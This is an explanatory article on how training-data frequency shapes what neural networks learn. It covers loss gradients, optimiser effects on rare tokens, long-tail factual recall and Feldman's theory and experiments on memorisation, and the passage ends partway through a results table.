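# Does deep learning weight patterns by their frequency in the training data? What memorisation studies show

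## What it means for a pattern to carry weight in training

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets those numbers using examples. A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a fragment of a word). In pretraining, the first stage of training, a program runs the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Some of that text occurs thousands of times and some only once. Frequent patterns therefore have more chances to shape the parameters than rare ones, which gave rise to the idea that deep learning weights patterns by their frequency.

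### The loss is an average over occurrences

Training lowers the cross-entropy loss. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define this loss at a single position in the text as −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that followed. With natural logarithms, a p of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a p of 0.01 gives 4.6. The loss on a batch of text is the average of these values over all its positions. To lower it, the program uses gradient descent. It computes the gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats with more text.

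Training works in much the same way outside language. In *SoK*, Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) describe training in general as minimising a sum of losses, with one term for each example. An example that appears 500 times in the data adds 500 terms to the sum, and none of those terms indicates whether the example is true or important.

Frequency enters the loss through the sum over training examples. It can mean a count (the number of times a pattern occurs) or a share (that count divided by the size of the training data). A pattern's signal weight is how much it influences what the trained model does. Algebra and experiments can settle whether signal weight follows frequency, since that is a fact about training, but whether frequency is a good guide to what is correct or useful is a judgement about the data that algebra about the loss can't settle.

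A model can fit its training text perfectly and still be wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe pretraining as fitting the distribution of text in a corpus that "inevitably contains errors and half-truths". A model that fits such a corpus perfectly will repeat its errors as often as they occur. Even if the data had no errors, they expect a base model (a model after pretraining only) to give some false answers about arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which no general rule helps to predict. Its error rate on those facts should be no lower than the fraction of them that occur exactly once in training. If 20% of the birthdays occur once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

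### Count times remaining error

A pattern's weight in training is its total effect on the model's scores, which is roughly the number of times it occurs multiplied by the model's remaining error on it. The network gives each token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If p is the probability of the token that came next, the slope of the loss, −log p, with respect to that token's score is p − 1. At each occurrence, a gradient descent step therefore pushes the score up in proportion to 1 − p, which is the model's remaining error on the token.

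Suppose pattern A occurs 990 times in the training data and pattern B occurs 10 times, in a different context. Early in training, the model gives the right continuation a probability of 0.01 in both cases. A's pull is 990 × 0.99 = 980.1 and B's is 10 × 0.99 = 9.9, so the pulls have the same ratio as the counts. Later, the model gives the right continuation a probability of 0.999 for A but still 0.01 for B. A's pull has fallen to 990 × 0.001 = 0.99, while B's is still 9.9. B's pull is now ten times A's, because a common pattern's pull nearly disappears once the model has learned it.

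Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, derive the same product formally. They analyse a linear softmax model with many classes, which are the possible next tokens. Once the model has begun to get a class right, the gradient on that class's parameters is approximately (1 − p) times the frequency of the class times the average input for it. Frequency then mostly affects how fast the model learns a class. On a simplified problem in which each class has its own distinct input, they prove that under gradient descent the loss on a class falls in proportion to 1/(frequency × time), so a class a hundred times rarer takes about a hundred times as long to reach the same loss.

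How much a model learns from a pattern also depends on the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into steps. Large language models are commonly trained with Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running measure of how large its recent gradients have been, so a parameter with persistently small gradients still moves. When Kunstner and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text, gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest tokens, while Adam made progress on tokens of all frequencies. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that a newer optimiser, Muon, learns rare classes more evenly than Adam does. Two training runs on identical data can therefore give the same rare pattern different weight if they use different optimisers.

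Much larger claims about rare tokens also depend on the error term. *TIDE* (2026) derives that the embedding (the internal vector) of a token that occurs once accumulates at most about a hundred-thousandth as much gradient signal as that of a token that occurs about a million times. The derivation assumes that the common token's gradient never drops below a fixed minimum, meaning that the model has not finished learning it. Without that assumption, the gap can narrow, as it does for A and B. Rarity also doesn't guarantee a large remaining error. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) examines a band of tokens that models predict well although the preceding context hardly ever occurred in training. Copying a word pair from earlier in the same passage would account for 61% of those predictions, against 11.2% elsewhere.

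### When the data disagree

A and B occurred in different contexts, so the model could learn both. Conflict is a different case. Let the same question stand in 100 documents, with the answer X in 90 and the answer Y in 10, and let nothing in the surrounding text show which kind of document it is. If the model gives X the probability p and Y the rest, its average loss on the answer is

L(p) = −0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p).

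The slope of L is −0.9/p + 0.1/(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0.9, where the loss is about 0.33. Raising p to 0.99 increases the loss to 0.47, because each of the ten documents with Y now has a loss of 4.6. Multiplying count by error gives the same answer. At p = 0.9, the documents with X push p up with a force of 90 × 0.1 = 9, and those with Y push it down with a force of 10 × 0.9 = 9, so p stops changing. In a direct conflict, the majority's push never falls to zero, because the minority keeps pushing p back down.

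According to *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026), the pretraining loss is generally lowest when a model's probabilities match the proportions in which each token follows each context in the data. Y therefore keeps its probability of one tenth. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) explains the intuition in terms of coverage, since a model can reach a low loss only by leaving some probability on everything in the reference text.

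Real models only approximate this. *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026) points out that probabilities match the data exactly only for an unconstrained model at the optimum, which a finite model with finite data may not reach. The optimiser can also add bias. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, shows that plain gradient descent settles where a token's average probability equals its frequency, while Adam-type methods can settle lower. In a small model trained on synthetic data with one setting of Adam, very rare tokens ended at about a fifteenth of their true frequency on average. A different setting almost eliminated the shortfall. When batches contain millions of tokens, Kar expects the bias to affect only extremely rare tokens, and leaves open whether anyone could measure it in a large model.

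This example depends heavily on the condition that nothing in the text distinguishes the two kinds of document. If all ten documents with Y were medical journals, a model could learn to predict Y after text that looks like a medical journal and X everywhere else, with near certainty in both cases. The form of the wrong answers may matter too. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) finds that in small models, preference follows frequency when the false answers come from one consistent rule, but much less clearly when they are random errors.

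Decoding is the step that picks a token from the model's probabilities. The simplest method, greedy decoding, always takes the most likely token, so a model that gives X a probability of 0.9 and Y 0.1 answers X every time. A 90% majority in the documents becomes 100% of outputs, as would a 51% majority. Random sampling would give Y in one answer out of ten. Many systems use something in between, dividing the scores by a number called the temperature before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of X rises from 0.9 to about 0.988, and at 0.1, the probability of Y falls to about one in 3.5 billion. According to Jurafsky and Martin, large language models mostly sample, because greedy text is generic and repetitive. The probabilities are therefore a better measure than the outputs of how much weight a minority answer got in training, since a model that never answers Y may still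 give it a probability exactly equal to its share of the data.

### What the count is a count of

"Ninety documents" can mean several things. They may be exact duplicates, such as one article copied unchanged to 90 websites. They may be near-duplicates, if each site has changed the headline or trimmed a paragraph, or paraphrases, if 90 writers have put the same content into their own words. One can also count how often a fact appears in any form, or count the members of a class, such as all photographs of dogs or, as Kunstner and colleagues do, all occurrences of one token.

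These counts can differ widely for the same data. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) searched 2.01 million news articles for near-duplicates, defined as pairs with an edit similarity above 0.7 on a scale where identical texts score 1. About 38,000 articles had at least one. Their examples include two automated reports on stock options, one about Digital Realty Trust and the other about Abercrombie & Fitch, with nearly identical wording but different dates and prices. Counting near-duplicate texts gives one pattern that occurs twice, while counting facts gives two sets of facts that occur once each. In another example, two sites report a recall of Butterball turkey in different words, so the fact occurs twice but much of the text occurs only once. A claim that "frequency" has some effect on a model is therefore hard to interpret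 without knowing which of these was counted.

### The long tail

Natural data tend to be very uneven, whichever unit one counts. Under Zipf's law, the usual approximation for words, the k-th most frequent word has a frequency proportional to 1/k, so the second word occurs half as often as the first and the thousandth occurs a thousandth as often. In a vocabulary of 100,000 words that obeyed the law exactly, the top ten would make up about 24% of all text, and the words beyond the thousandth place would together make up about 38%. These less frequent words form a long tail, meaning many items that each occur rarely but together make up much of the data.

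When two classes are in a ratio of 99 to 1, as Kunstner and colleagues note, the minority is only 1% of the data, and a model could ignore it with little effect on its average loss. In long-tailed data, rare patterns together make up a significant share of the examples, so ignoring them all would noticeably raise the average loss. The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman starts from this fact in his theory that good performance on long-tailed data requires memorising rare examples.

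The tail also contains mistakes. A mislabelled photograph and a correct photograph of an unusual bird are both rare because few others are like them. Usynin and colleagues, following Feldman, describe low-quality or mislabelled examples as statistically indistinguishable at training time from useful examples of rare groups, so the fact that an example appears only once doesn't indicate whether it is a mistake or useful.

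### Two kinds of memorisation

Researchers often measure how strongly a model has learned a particular text by testing whether it has memorised it. "Memorisation" has two meanings, and repeating a text in training affects the two kinds in opposite ways. Verbatim memorisation means that the model can reproduce a training passage word for word. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard test, in which the experimenter gives the model the beginning of a passage and checks whether it produces the exact continuation.

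Counterfactual memorisation means that the model gets an example right only because that example was in its training data. Zhang and colleagues define it as a difference:

mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models that had x in training) − (average accuracy on x of models that did not).

Accuracy here is the fraction of tokens in x for which the model's most likely guess is correct. To estimate the difference, they trained 400 small models for each dataset, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. For every document, they then compared the models that had seen it with those that had not. As *TRAP* (2026) explains, both groups learn from the same kind of data, so anything a model would have learned about x anyway cancels out. The method requires training a large number of models.

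An old news item in capital letters scored 0.65 on this measure, and the two stock-option reports scored about 0.04. Among articles with near-duplicates, the score fell as the number of near-duplicates rose (correlation −0.39), whereas measures of reproduced text rise with repetition. The score falls because models that missed a document may still have seen a near-duplicate, which lets them predict the document nearly as well as models that trained on it. If a document has ten near-duplicates and each model sees a random quarter of the data, about 94% of the models that missed the document saw at least one of them. The models were small and went over their data 60 times, so the particular scores may not carry over to large models, but the fall with duplication follows from how the measure is defined. The hardest documents, many of them garbled or in a foreign language, also scored low, but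 because even the models that had trained on them could not predict them.

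## The view that training weights patterns by how often they occur

The simplest account is that training weights patterns by frequency, so a model learns best what occurs most often in its data. Researchers can test this descriptive claim by counting patterns in the data and measuring what the trained model gets right. The view also has a normative version, that training should work this way because a claim found in many documents is more likely to be true than a claim found in only one.

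### Counting the documents behind a fact

The best-known evidence for the descriptive form is *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, in which Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model's accuracy on a factual question depends on how many training documents are relevant to it. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

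They found such documents with an entity linker, a program that matches each mention of a person, place or thing to its entry in a reference database. They ran it over five training datasets, totalling 2.1 terabytes of text, which took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. They then ran it over the questions and answers in two standard collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and picked one entity from each question and one from its answer. They discarded questions with a count of zero, which was probably a linking error, so the results don't cover facts missing from the training data.

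The count of relevant documents is rough. When Kandpal and colleagues read one relevant document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some of it. A fact with 100 "relevant documents" may therefore have only about 33 that state it.

Even so, accuracy rose steeply with the count. The largest model they tested, the 176-billion-parameter version of the open model BLOOM, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly at around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% at around 10,000. That is about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase, so each additional document adds much less than the one before. Frequency alone wasn't enough for high accuracy. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest, which has 560 million parameters.

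Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are harder in themselves, and found that they were, if anything, easier. People who answered Natural Questions with the relevant text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Models showed the same trend when the prompt included the Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer. The models' difficulty was in answering these questions from memory.

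The fame of the subjects alone doesn't explain the models' accuracy. Accuracy also correlates with counts of documents that mention only the question's entity, or only the answer's, but those correlations disappeared among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents. For example, a model trained on many documents about Dante and many about Florence can still fail to answer where he was born if few documents mention both.

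### Retraining without the documents

To test whether the documents cause the correct answers, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a filtered crawl of the web. They grouped TriviaQA questions by the number of relevant documents (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) and sampled 100 questions from each group. They then deleted every document relevant to a sampled question and trained a second model on what was left. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. On questions with few, the difference was small, because the first model had rarely answered them correctly either.

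This is good evidence that the correlation is causal, but it has limits. The experiment didn't measure how much accuracy each extra document adds, because the deletion took every count to zero rather than, say, from 1,000 to 100. The deletion also removed about 30% of C4, which must have included a lot of other text about the same people and places, and the second model trained for 30% fewer steps.

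Frequency also matters for patterns more abstract than facts. In *How Rare Events Shape the Learning Curves of Hierarchical Data*, Kang, Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) studied networks that classify artificial data built from grammar-like rules whose frequencies follow a Zipf law with exponent a. The networks' error falls in proportion to the number of examples raised to the power −a/(1 + a), so when a = 1, halving the error takes four times as much data.

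### How large a model rare facts would need

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how much increasing model size would help. They plotted the BLOOM models' accuracy on questions from Natural Questions that had fewer than 100 relevant documents against the logarithm of model size, and a straight line fitted the points very well (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit). Extending the line to human accuracy gave an estimate of over 10¹⁸ parameters, more than five million times the size of the largest BLOOM. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure, 10¹⁵. Both figures are extrapolations far beyond the tested models, whose sizes span a factor of about 300.

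Results on current models change how that estimate should be read. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests models on 1,094 questions about long-tail facts. The three strongest models recalled at least one verified answer to all but 2.19% to 2.65% of them. Within the Qwen3.5 family of open models, the share of questions with no verified answer recalled fell from 81.35% at 2 billion parameters to 8.50% at 397 billion. These models have far fewer than 10¹⁸ parameters. The test is more lenient than Kandpal's in one respect, because a question can have several verified answers and a model needs to recall only one. On the stricter measure of complete recall, the largest Qwen3.5 model scored 32.27%, and the best open model, with over a trillion parameters, scored 52.38%.

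The straight-line relation has held up better than the number derived from it. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that factual recall still rises with the logarithm of model size across 16 models of 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, although the fit is looser (R² = 0.794). Llama models consistently recall more than the common line predicts, while Gemma and Qwen models recall less, which the paper attributes to differences such as training procedure and data curation. A line fitted to one family therefore can't show how large a model from another family would need to be to reach a given level of recall. The trend is still regular enough that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses it to estimate the undisclosed size of commercial models from how many obscure facts they recall.

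Kandpal's result is best read as showing which facts a model of a given size can produce when asked. It doesn't show that the other facts are absent from the model. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that frontier models encode rare facts almost as often as popular ones but recall them less reliably.

### Why gradient descent is slow on rare classes

Kunstner and colleagues offer a mechanism for the correlation between count and accuracy, although they count classes, such as tokens, rather than facts. In a GPT-2 experiment, they sorted the tokens by frequency and divided them into ten groups, each making up about 10% of the text. After 15,000 steps of plain gradient descent, the average loss on the least frequent group was still higher than before training. The groups' losses separated by frequency in the same way on text the model had not trained on.

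Rare tokens might be hard to predict for reasons other than rarity, so researchers built a dataset in which the rare classes were easy to learn. They started with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with ten classes and about 5,000 images per class. They copied images and added one of 1,024 small barcodes to a corner of each copy, treating every combination of digit and barcode as a new class. This gave 10,240 extra classes with five images each, so the common and rare classes each made up about half of the data. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half, while Adam learned both halves. When the network trained on the barcoded images alone, where all classes are equally frequent, both optimisers reached negligible error within 200 steps. Gradient descent therefore stalled on the barcoded images only when it had to learn them alongside classes a thousand times more common.

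Kunstner and colleagues explain the stall with a simple model in which each class k has its own parameter w_k and a loss of ½w_k². Training minimises the average of these losses, weighted by the class frequencies π_k. The gradient for w_k is then π_k w_k, so a step of size α multiplies w_k by 1 − απ_k. All classes share one step size, and the most common class limits it, because a step size much above 1/π₁, where π₁ is that class's frequency, makes its parameter overshoot and training unstable. At α = 1/π₁, the most common class reaches its minimum in one step. A class a hundred times rarer closes only 1% of its remaining distance per step, and needs about 458 steps to close 99% of its initial distance.

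Sign descent avoids this problem by moving every parameter by the same fixed amount and using the gradient only to decide the direction. Since π_k changes the size of the gradient but not its sign, common and rare classes move at the same speed. Adam rescales each gradient, which has much the same effect. When Kunstner and colleagues compared methods on several problems, changing the direction of the update in this way helped rare classes more than rescaling the whole update or adding momentum (a running average of past gradients).

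A short derivation shows where the rate of 1/(frequency × time) comes from on the simplified problem in which each class has its own distinct input. Let m be the gap between the score of the correct class and the scores of the others. Under gradient descent, m grows at a rate of about π_k(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class. Once p is close to 1, the loss ℓ = −log p is approximately 1 − p and shrinks in proportion to e^(−m). Hence

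dℓ/dt ≈ −π_k ℓ², which gives ℓ ≈ 1/(π_k t).

The gap m grows at a rate proportional to the frequency, and this growth slows as the error shrinks. Under sign descent, m grows at a constant rate that doesn't depend on the frequency, so the loss falls exponentially with time.

Dividing by the size of the gradient could make steps too large, but it works here because the curvature is low where the gradient is small. Curvature is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as a parameter moves, and an optimiser can safely take larger steps where it is low. In a linear softmax model with many classes, once the model has begun to get class k right, the curvature for that class is proportional to p(1 − p)π_k, so it scales with frequency just as the gradient does. Dividing by the gradient's size therefore also divides, approximately, by the curvature, and rare classes get the larger steps that their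 low curvature allows.

Gradient descent eventually fits the rare classes, and Kunstner and colleagues describe the gap as mainly occurring early in training, although on a large problem this early phase can last for the whole run. Imbalance alone isn't enough to cause the slowdown, since gradient descent learns every class quickly if the inputs of all the examples are nearly orthogonal (at right angles to each other, so that learning one doesn't affect another). Kunstner and colleagues also don't claim that imbalance is the only reason for Adam's advantage on language. *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025) mentions a rival account, that much of the gap arises because gradient descent can't sustain large effective learning rates.

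*Softsign* (2026) varies how heavy the tail of token frequencies is in a simple next-token model and finds that sign-based updates become more useful as the tail gets heavier. Over a broad middle range of tail heaviness, gradually switching from sign-based updates to ordinary ones works better than using either alone.

### Whether the effect belongs to training or to the optimiser

The choice of optimiser affects how well a model learns rare patterns, which is evidence against the idea that learning them slowly is a law of gradient-based training. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* compares Muon, Adam and gradient descent with momentum on synthetic biographies of more than 200,000 people, whose frequencies in the training data follow a power law. The researchers trained a model with 160 million parameters to answer questions about details such as a person's birthday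 and employer. All three optimisers came close to perfect accuracy on the people who appeared most often. On the rarest people, gradient descent did poorly, Adam did better, and Muon did best.

The proposed explanation treats parts of the network as an associative memory, a matrix that stores facts as pairs of vectors. Multiplying the matrix by the vector for "the United Nations headquarters is located in" should give the vector for "New York City". The matrix is a sum with one term per fact. The gradient has the same form, but each term is scaled by the fact's frequency and remaining error. The gradient can be split into perpendicular directions, each with a strength called a singular value. If the vectors for different facts are roughly perpendicular, as the researchers found in a Llama 3 model, these strengths largely reflect how often the facts occur. Muon sets all the strengths to 1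 before taking its step, so the network learns common and rare facts at the same rate.

Adam also evens out the updates, but separately for each number in the matrix. Each number usually mixes contributions from many facts, so the result depends on how the facts' vectors overlap. The paper proves this for a single step, large enough for the best-learned fact to reach a probability of 1 − ε for some small ε. With Muon, the worst-learned fact then has almost the same probability. With gradient descent, its probability shrinks towards zero as the number of facts K grows. If a fifth of the facts account for four fifths of the data, the paper's bound on that probability shrinks roughly as K^(−0.94). With sign descent, which the paper uses as a simplified version of Adam, the worst-learned fact does as well as the best for some arrangements of the vectors, but for others its probability shrinks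 at least as fast as K^(−0.3).

If this explanation is right, Muon should help most in the layers that store facts, and the paper's results on web text fit this prediction. A model trained entirely with Adam had a validation loss of 3.92 after 10,000 steps, against 3.57 with Muon. Using Muon only for the feed-forward layers and the attention matrices that carry content between positions lowered the loss to 3.59, nearly the whole improvement. Using it only for the attention matrices that determine how much weight each position gets lowered the loss to 3.89.

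*Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory beyond one step. It shows that in such a memory, gradient descent reduces the loss on a fact at the same rate that Kunstner and colleagues found for classes. A simplified Muon without momentum reduces the loss on every fact exponentially and at nearly the same speed. The paper also covers noisy data in which the frequencies of groups of facts follow a power law with exponent β. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the avoidable part of the loss after T steps is then at least about 1/T^(1 − 1/β) with gradient descent and at most about 1/T² with Muon. For β = 2, cutting the avoidable loss tenfold at these rates takes about a hundred times as many steps with gradient descent and about three times as many with Muon.

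Their experiments are small but support the same conclusion. On an unbalanced version of MNIST, Muon with momentum was more accurate than AdamW, a common variant of Adam, on the rare group and about equally accurate on the common one. The theory assumes at least as many dimensions as facts, so there is always room for every fact. It therefore doesn't show whether a fact must reach some minimum frequency before a full model will store it. There is also evidence that part of the benefit is learning rare patterns sooner. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) summarises work by Vasudeva and colleagues in which a close relative of Muon learned all the main components of the data at similar rates and did better on minority groups early in training.

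The optimiser strongly affects how fast a model learns rare patterns, but it doesn't change which probabilities minimise the loss. When Li and colleagues add wrong answers to the data, a model still gets the lowest loss by giving each answer a probability equal to its share of the answers. Muon can help a model learn a rare fact faster when nothing contradicts it, but it gives a minority answer no extra weight against a conflicting majority answer.

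Optimisers that learn rare tokens quickly, such as Adam, may also miss this target. Kar attributes Adam's shortfall on very rare tokens to its measure of recent gradient size. This measure is largest just after a token appears, which shrinks the step that raises the token's probability. It then decays until the token next appears, so the many small steps that lower the probability become relatively larger. In Kar's small synthetic language, gradient descent with momentum ended closest to the known true probabilities, with a divergence of 0.094, compared with 0.228 and 0.159 for Adam at two settings.

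### Why frequency might be a good guide

One argument for weighting patterns by frequency is that it makes a model more useful. A model with limited capacity has to get some things wrong, and errors on common patterns will affect more users if people ask about roughly what they write about. Kandpal and colleagues offer some support for this, as they found that TriviaQA questions mostly concern facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents. But trivia is only one use, and a specialist's questions might almost all be about rare facts.

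The argument about truth is that a question often has only one right answer but many wrong ones. If several people misremember the year of a battle for unrelated reasons, they'll tend to give different years, while those who remember it correctly will all give the same one. When errors are independent in this way, the most common answer is more reliable than a typical source.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and 11 sources each have a 60% chance of being right, independently of one another. The majority is right if at least six of them are. The probability that exactly k sources are right is C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11 − k), where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k sources out of 11. Adding this up for k from 6 to 11 gives a 75.3% chance that the majority is right, compared with 60% for any single source. With 101 such sources, the majority has about a 98% chance of being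 right.

Now suppose that the 11 documents are copies of one source. They are all right or all wrong together, so the majority is right 60% of the time, as often as the one source. Their agreement is also much weaker evidence that they are right. If both answers are equally likely to begin with, agreement among 11 independent sources gives odds of 1.5¹¹, or about 86 to 1, that they are right, while agreement among 11 copies gives odds of only 1.5 to 1.

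A few copies are enough to cause most of the loss in reliability. If five of the 11 documents are copies of one source and the other six are independent, the majority is right only about 62% of the time. The five copies are all right or all wrong together, and when they're wrong, the majority is right only if all six of the others are right. Discarding four of the copies leaves seven independent documents, whose majority is right 71% of the time.

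The argument therefore depends on the sources being independent, but they must also have some competence. If each of the 11 were independent but right only 40% of the time, a majority of them would be right about 25% of the time, which is worse than a single source. Even when most sources are wrong, though, the most common answer can still be right if the errors are spread over many alternatives. In the noise model of Li and colleagues, each label has probability α of being drawn at random from all K possible answers, and is otherwise correct. With α = 0.9 and K = 1,000, about 90% of the labels are wrong, yet the correct answer has a probability of about 0.101, over a hundred times the 0.0009 for each wrong answer. A model that matched those proportions and always gave its most likely answer would always be right.

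That is about as favourable to frequency as data can be, and web text is less so. News sites reprint agency reports, and other pages copy encyclopaedia entries, including their mistakes. A popular misconception produces the same wrong answer in many documents even without copying. Collecting datasets separately doesn't guarantee variety either. When Kandpal and colleagues ranked TriviaQA questions by their number of relevant documents in each of five datasets, the rankings from any two datasets correlated at between 0.87 and 0.97. This shows that the datasets cover the same subjects to similar degrees. It doesn't show that they share errors, but a pattern that is common in all five may still owe its frequency to a few original sources.

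The training loss counts every copy as a separate text, but the argument for trusting frequency depends on counting independent sources.

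## The view that rare examples matter more than their number suggests

Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a pattern's importance depends on more than its frequency. In his account, a model that ignored every pattern that occurs only once in its training data would lose a lot of accuracy, because there are many such patterns and some of them will appear again in new data.

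He began with a puzzle about image classifiers. They typically get 95–100% of their training examples right, including mislabelled ones, even when they get only 50–80% of new examples right. Networks reach over 90% training accuracy even on a version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in which every label is random. According to textbook theory, models should be trained with regularisation, meaning any technique that limits how closely they fit the training data, so that they learn the general pattern and not the oddities. The most accurate classifiers fitted the oddities anyway, and existing theory didn't explain why that should help.

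### Why a learner can't skip the oddities

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, which are groups of similar examples. The class "bird", for instance, includes photos of many species, taken close up, in foliage or against the sky. Subpopulation frequencies are long-tailed, so many subpopulations will appear exactly once in a training set. The learner doesn't know the frequencies in advance and can't reliably predict a subpopulation's label until it has seen an example from that subpopulation.

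A photograph that resembles nothing else in the training set may come from a subpopulation that makes up about 1/n of all data. Learning its label then lowers the error rate by about 1/n, because about one new image in every n will resemble it. The photograph may instead be an outlier from a subpopulation so rare that the model will probably never be given another member, in which case learning its label gains nothing. A single example isn't enough to distinguish the two cases. A model that doesn't fit outliers will therefore also miss the useful examples, and long-tailed data contains enough of those to affect accuracy noticeably.

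A model can fit such an example only by memorising its label, because it can't infer the label from the other examples. This is counterfactual memorisation, measured on a label rather than on a passage of text.

### The cost of leaving once-seen examples unfitted

The main theorem gives a lower bound on the error of any learning algorithm. For subpopulations that appear once, it is

error ≥ best achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of once-seen examples the model gets wrong).

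The coefficient τ₁ is the cost of each such mistake. Let α be the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation, and let E denote an average over the possible values of α. Then

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)].

The probability that a subpopulation of frequency α appears exactly once among n examples is proportional to α(1 − α)^(n−1). The ratio is therefore the average frequency of the subpopulations that appeared once. A model that doesn't learn one of them will, on average, get that fraction of new data wrong.

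Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples. Half of all data comes from 500 "uncommon" subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in 1,000, and the other half comes from 500,000 "freak" subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in 1,000,000. On average, about 184 uncommon subpopulations and 500 freak ones will appear exactly once in the training set. A once-seen example therefore has a 27% chance of being uncommon, and τ₁ is about 0.27 × 1/1,000 = 0.00027. A model that gets all 684 once-seen examples wrong loses about 18.5 percentage points of accuracy on new data.

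Almost all of that loss comes from the 184 uncommon subpopulations. If the learner could identify the 500 freak ones and skip them, it would lose only about 0.05 percentage points. Since it can't, it does best to memorise all 684, although nearly three quarters of them are practically useless. A second occurrence would show that a subpopulation is almost certainly uncommon rather than freak, because about 92 uncommon subpopulations appear exactly twice, compared with an average of 0.25 freak ones.

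Feldman also calculates the added error from not fitting rare examples when there are 50,000 subpopulations with Zipf-distributed frequencies and n = 50,000 training examples. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their subpopulation, and each one that the model fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to its error rate. With ten equally common classes, a model that does no better than guessing on these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable. The best achievable rate is about 15% because many subpopulations never appear in training.

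Rare examples matter more than their number suggests because nothing else in the data can replace them. Removing one of 500 similar photographs has almost no effect on a model, since it can learn the same thing from the other 499, but if the only photograph of its kind is removed, the model has to guess whenever that kind comes up. The training loss already reflects some of this, since a pattern's influence on training is its count times the model's remaining error, and the error on an example that the model can't predict from the others stays high until the model fits it.

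The result depends on the shape of the tail. Feldman proves that if no subpopulation has a frequency anywhere near 1/n, not fitting the once-seen examples adds negligible error, however many there are. Realistic images never recur exactly, so for them the theory also depends on what he calls coupling, meaning that fitting one example changes the model's predictions for the rest of its subpopulation. He proves this for certain linear classifiers and gives reasons to expect it in neural networks, but doesn't prove it there.

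Limiting memorisation should therefore harm small groups most. Feldman considers two groups with equally varied data, one with 50,000 training examples and the other with 10,000. If training can raise the chance of getting any example right by at most one half, the bound gives an accuracy loss of about 1.5 percentage points for the larger group and 3.5 for the smaller. This fits earlier results on differential privacy, a guarantee that no single training example has much effect on the trained model. In one case he cites, adding the guarantee reduced accuracy on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, from 92.8% to 82.7%. Better private training methods may recover some of that loss, but he expects part of it to be unavoidable.

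### Removing memorised images from the training data

Nobody knows the true subpopulations in a collection of photographs, so researchers can't check the theory's assumptions directly. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) tested two of its predictions instead. The first is that removing memorised examples from the training data should lower accuracy on new images. The second is that many individual training images should each enable a network to classify a particular test image correctly.

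Measuring memorisation by removing one image at a time would have taken millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 images. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data, then compared the networks trained on a given image with those that weren't. Zhang and colleagues later applied this method to news articles. Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks each for MNIST and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and 2,000 for ImageNet. An image's memorisation score is the difference between the two groups' accuracy on that image, and its influence on a test image is the difference between their accuracy on the test image.

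About 32% of ImageNet's training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing them all reduced test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for removing the same number of images at random. Memorised images therefore contributed more to accuracy than average, as the theory predicts, but the difference was modest. Images with scores near 1 were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled. On MNIST, where the images vary little and each class has thousands of examples, memorisation mattered much less.

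The evidence about individual images is stronger. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class where the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points.

| Dataset | Pairs found | Test images affected | Share of test set | Affected by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
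| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

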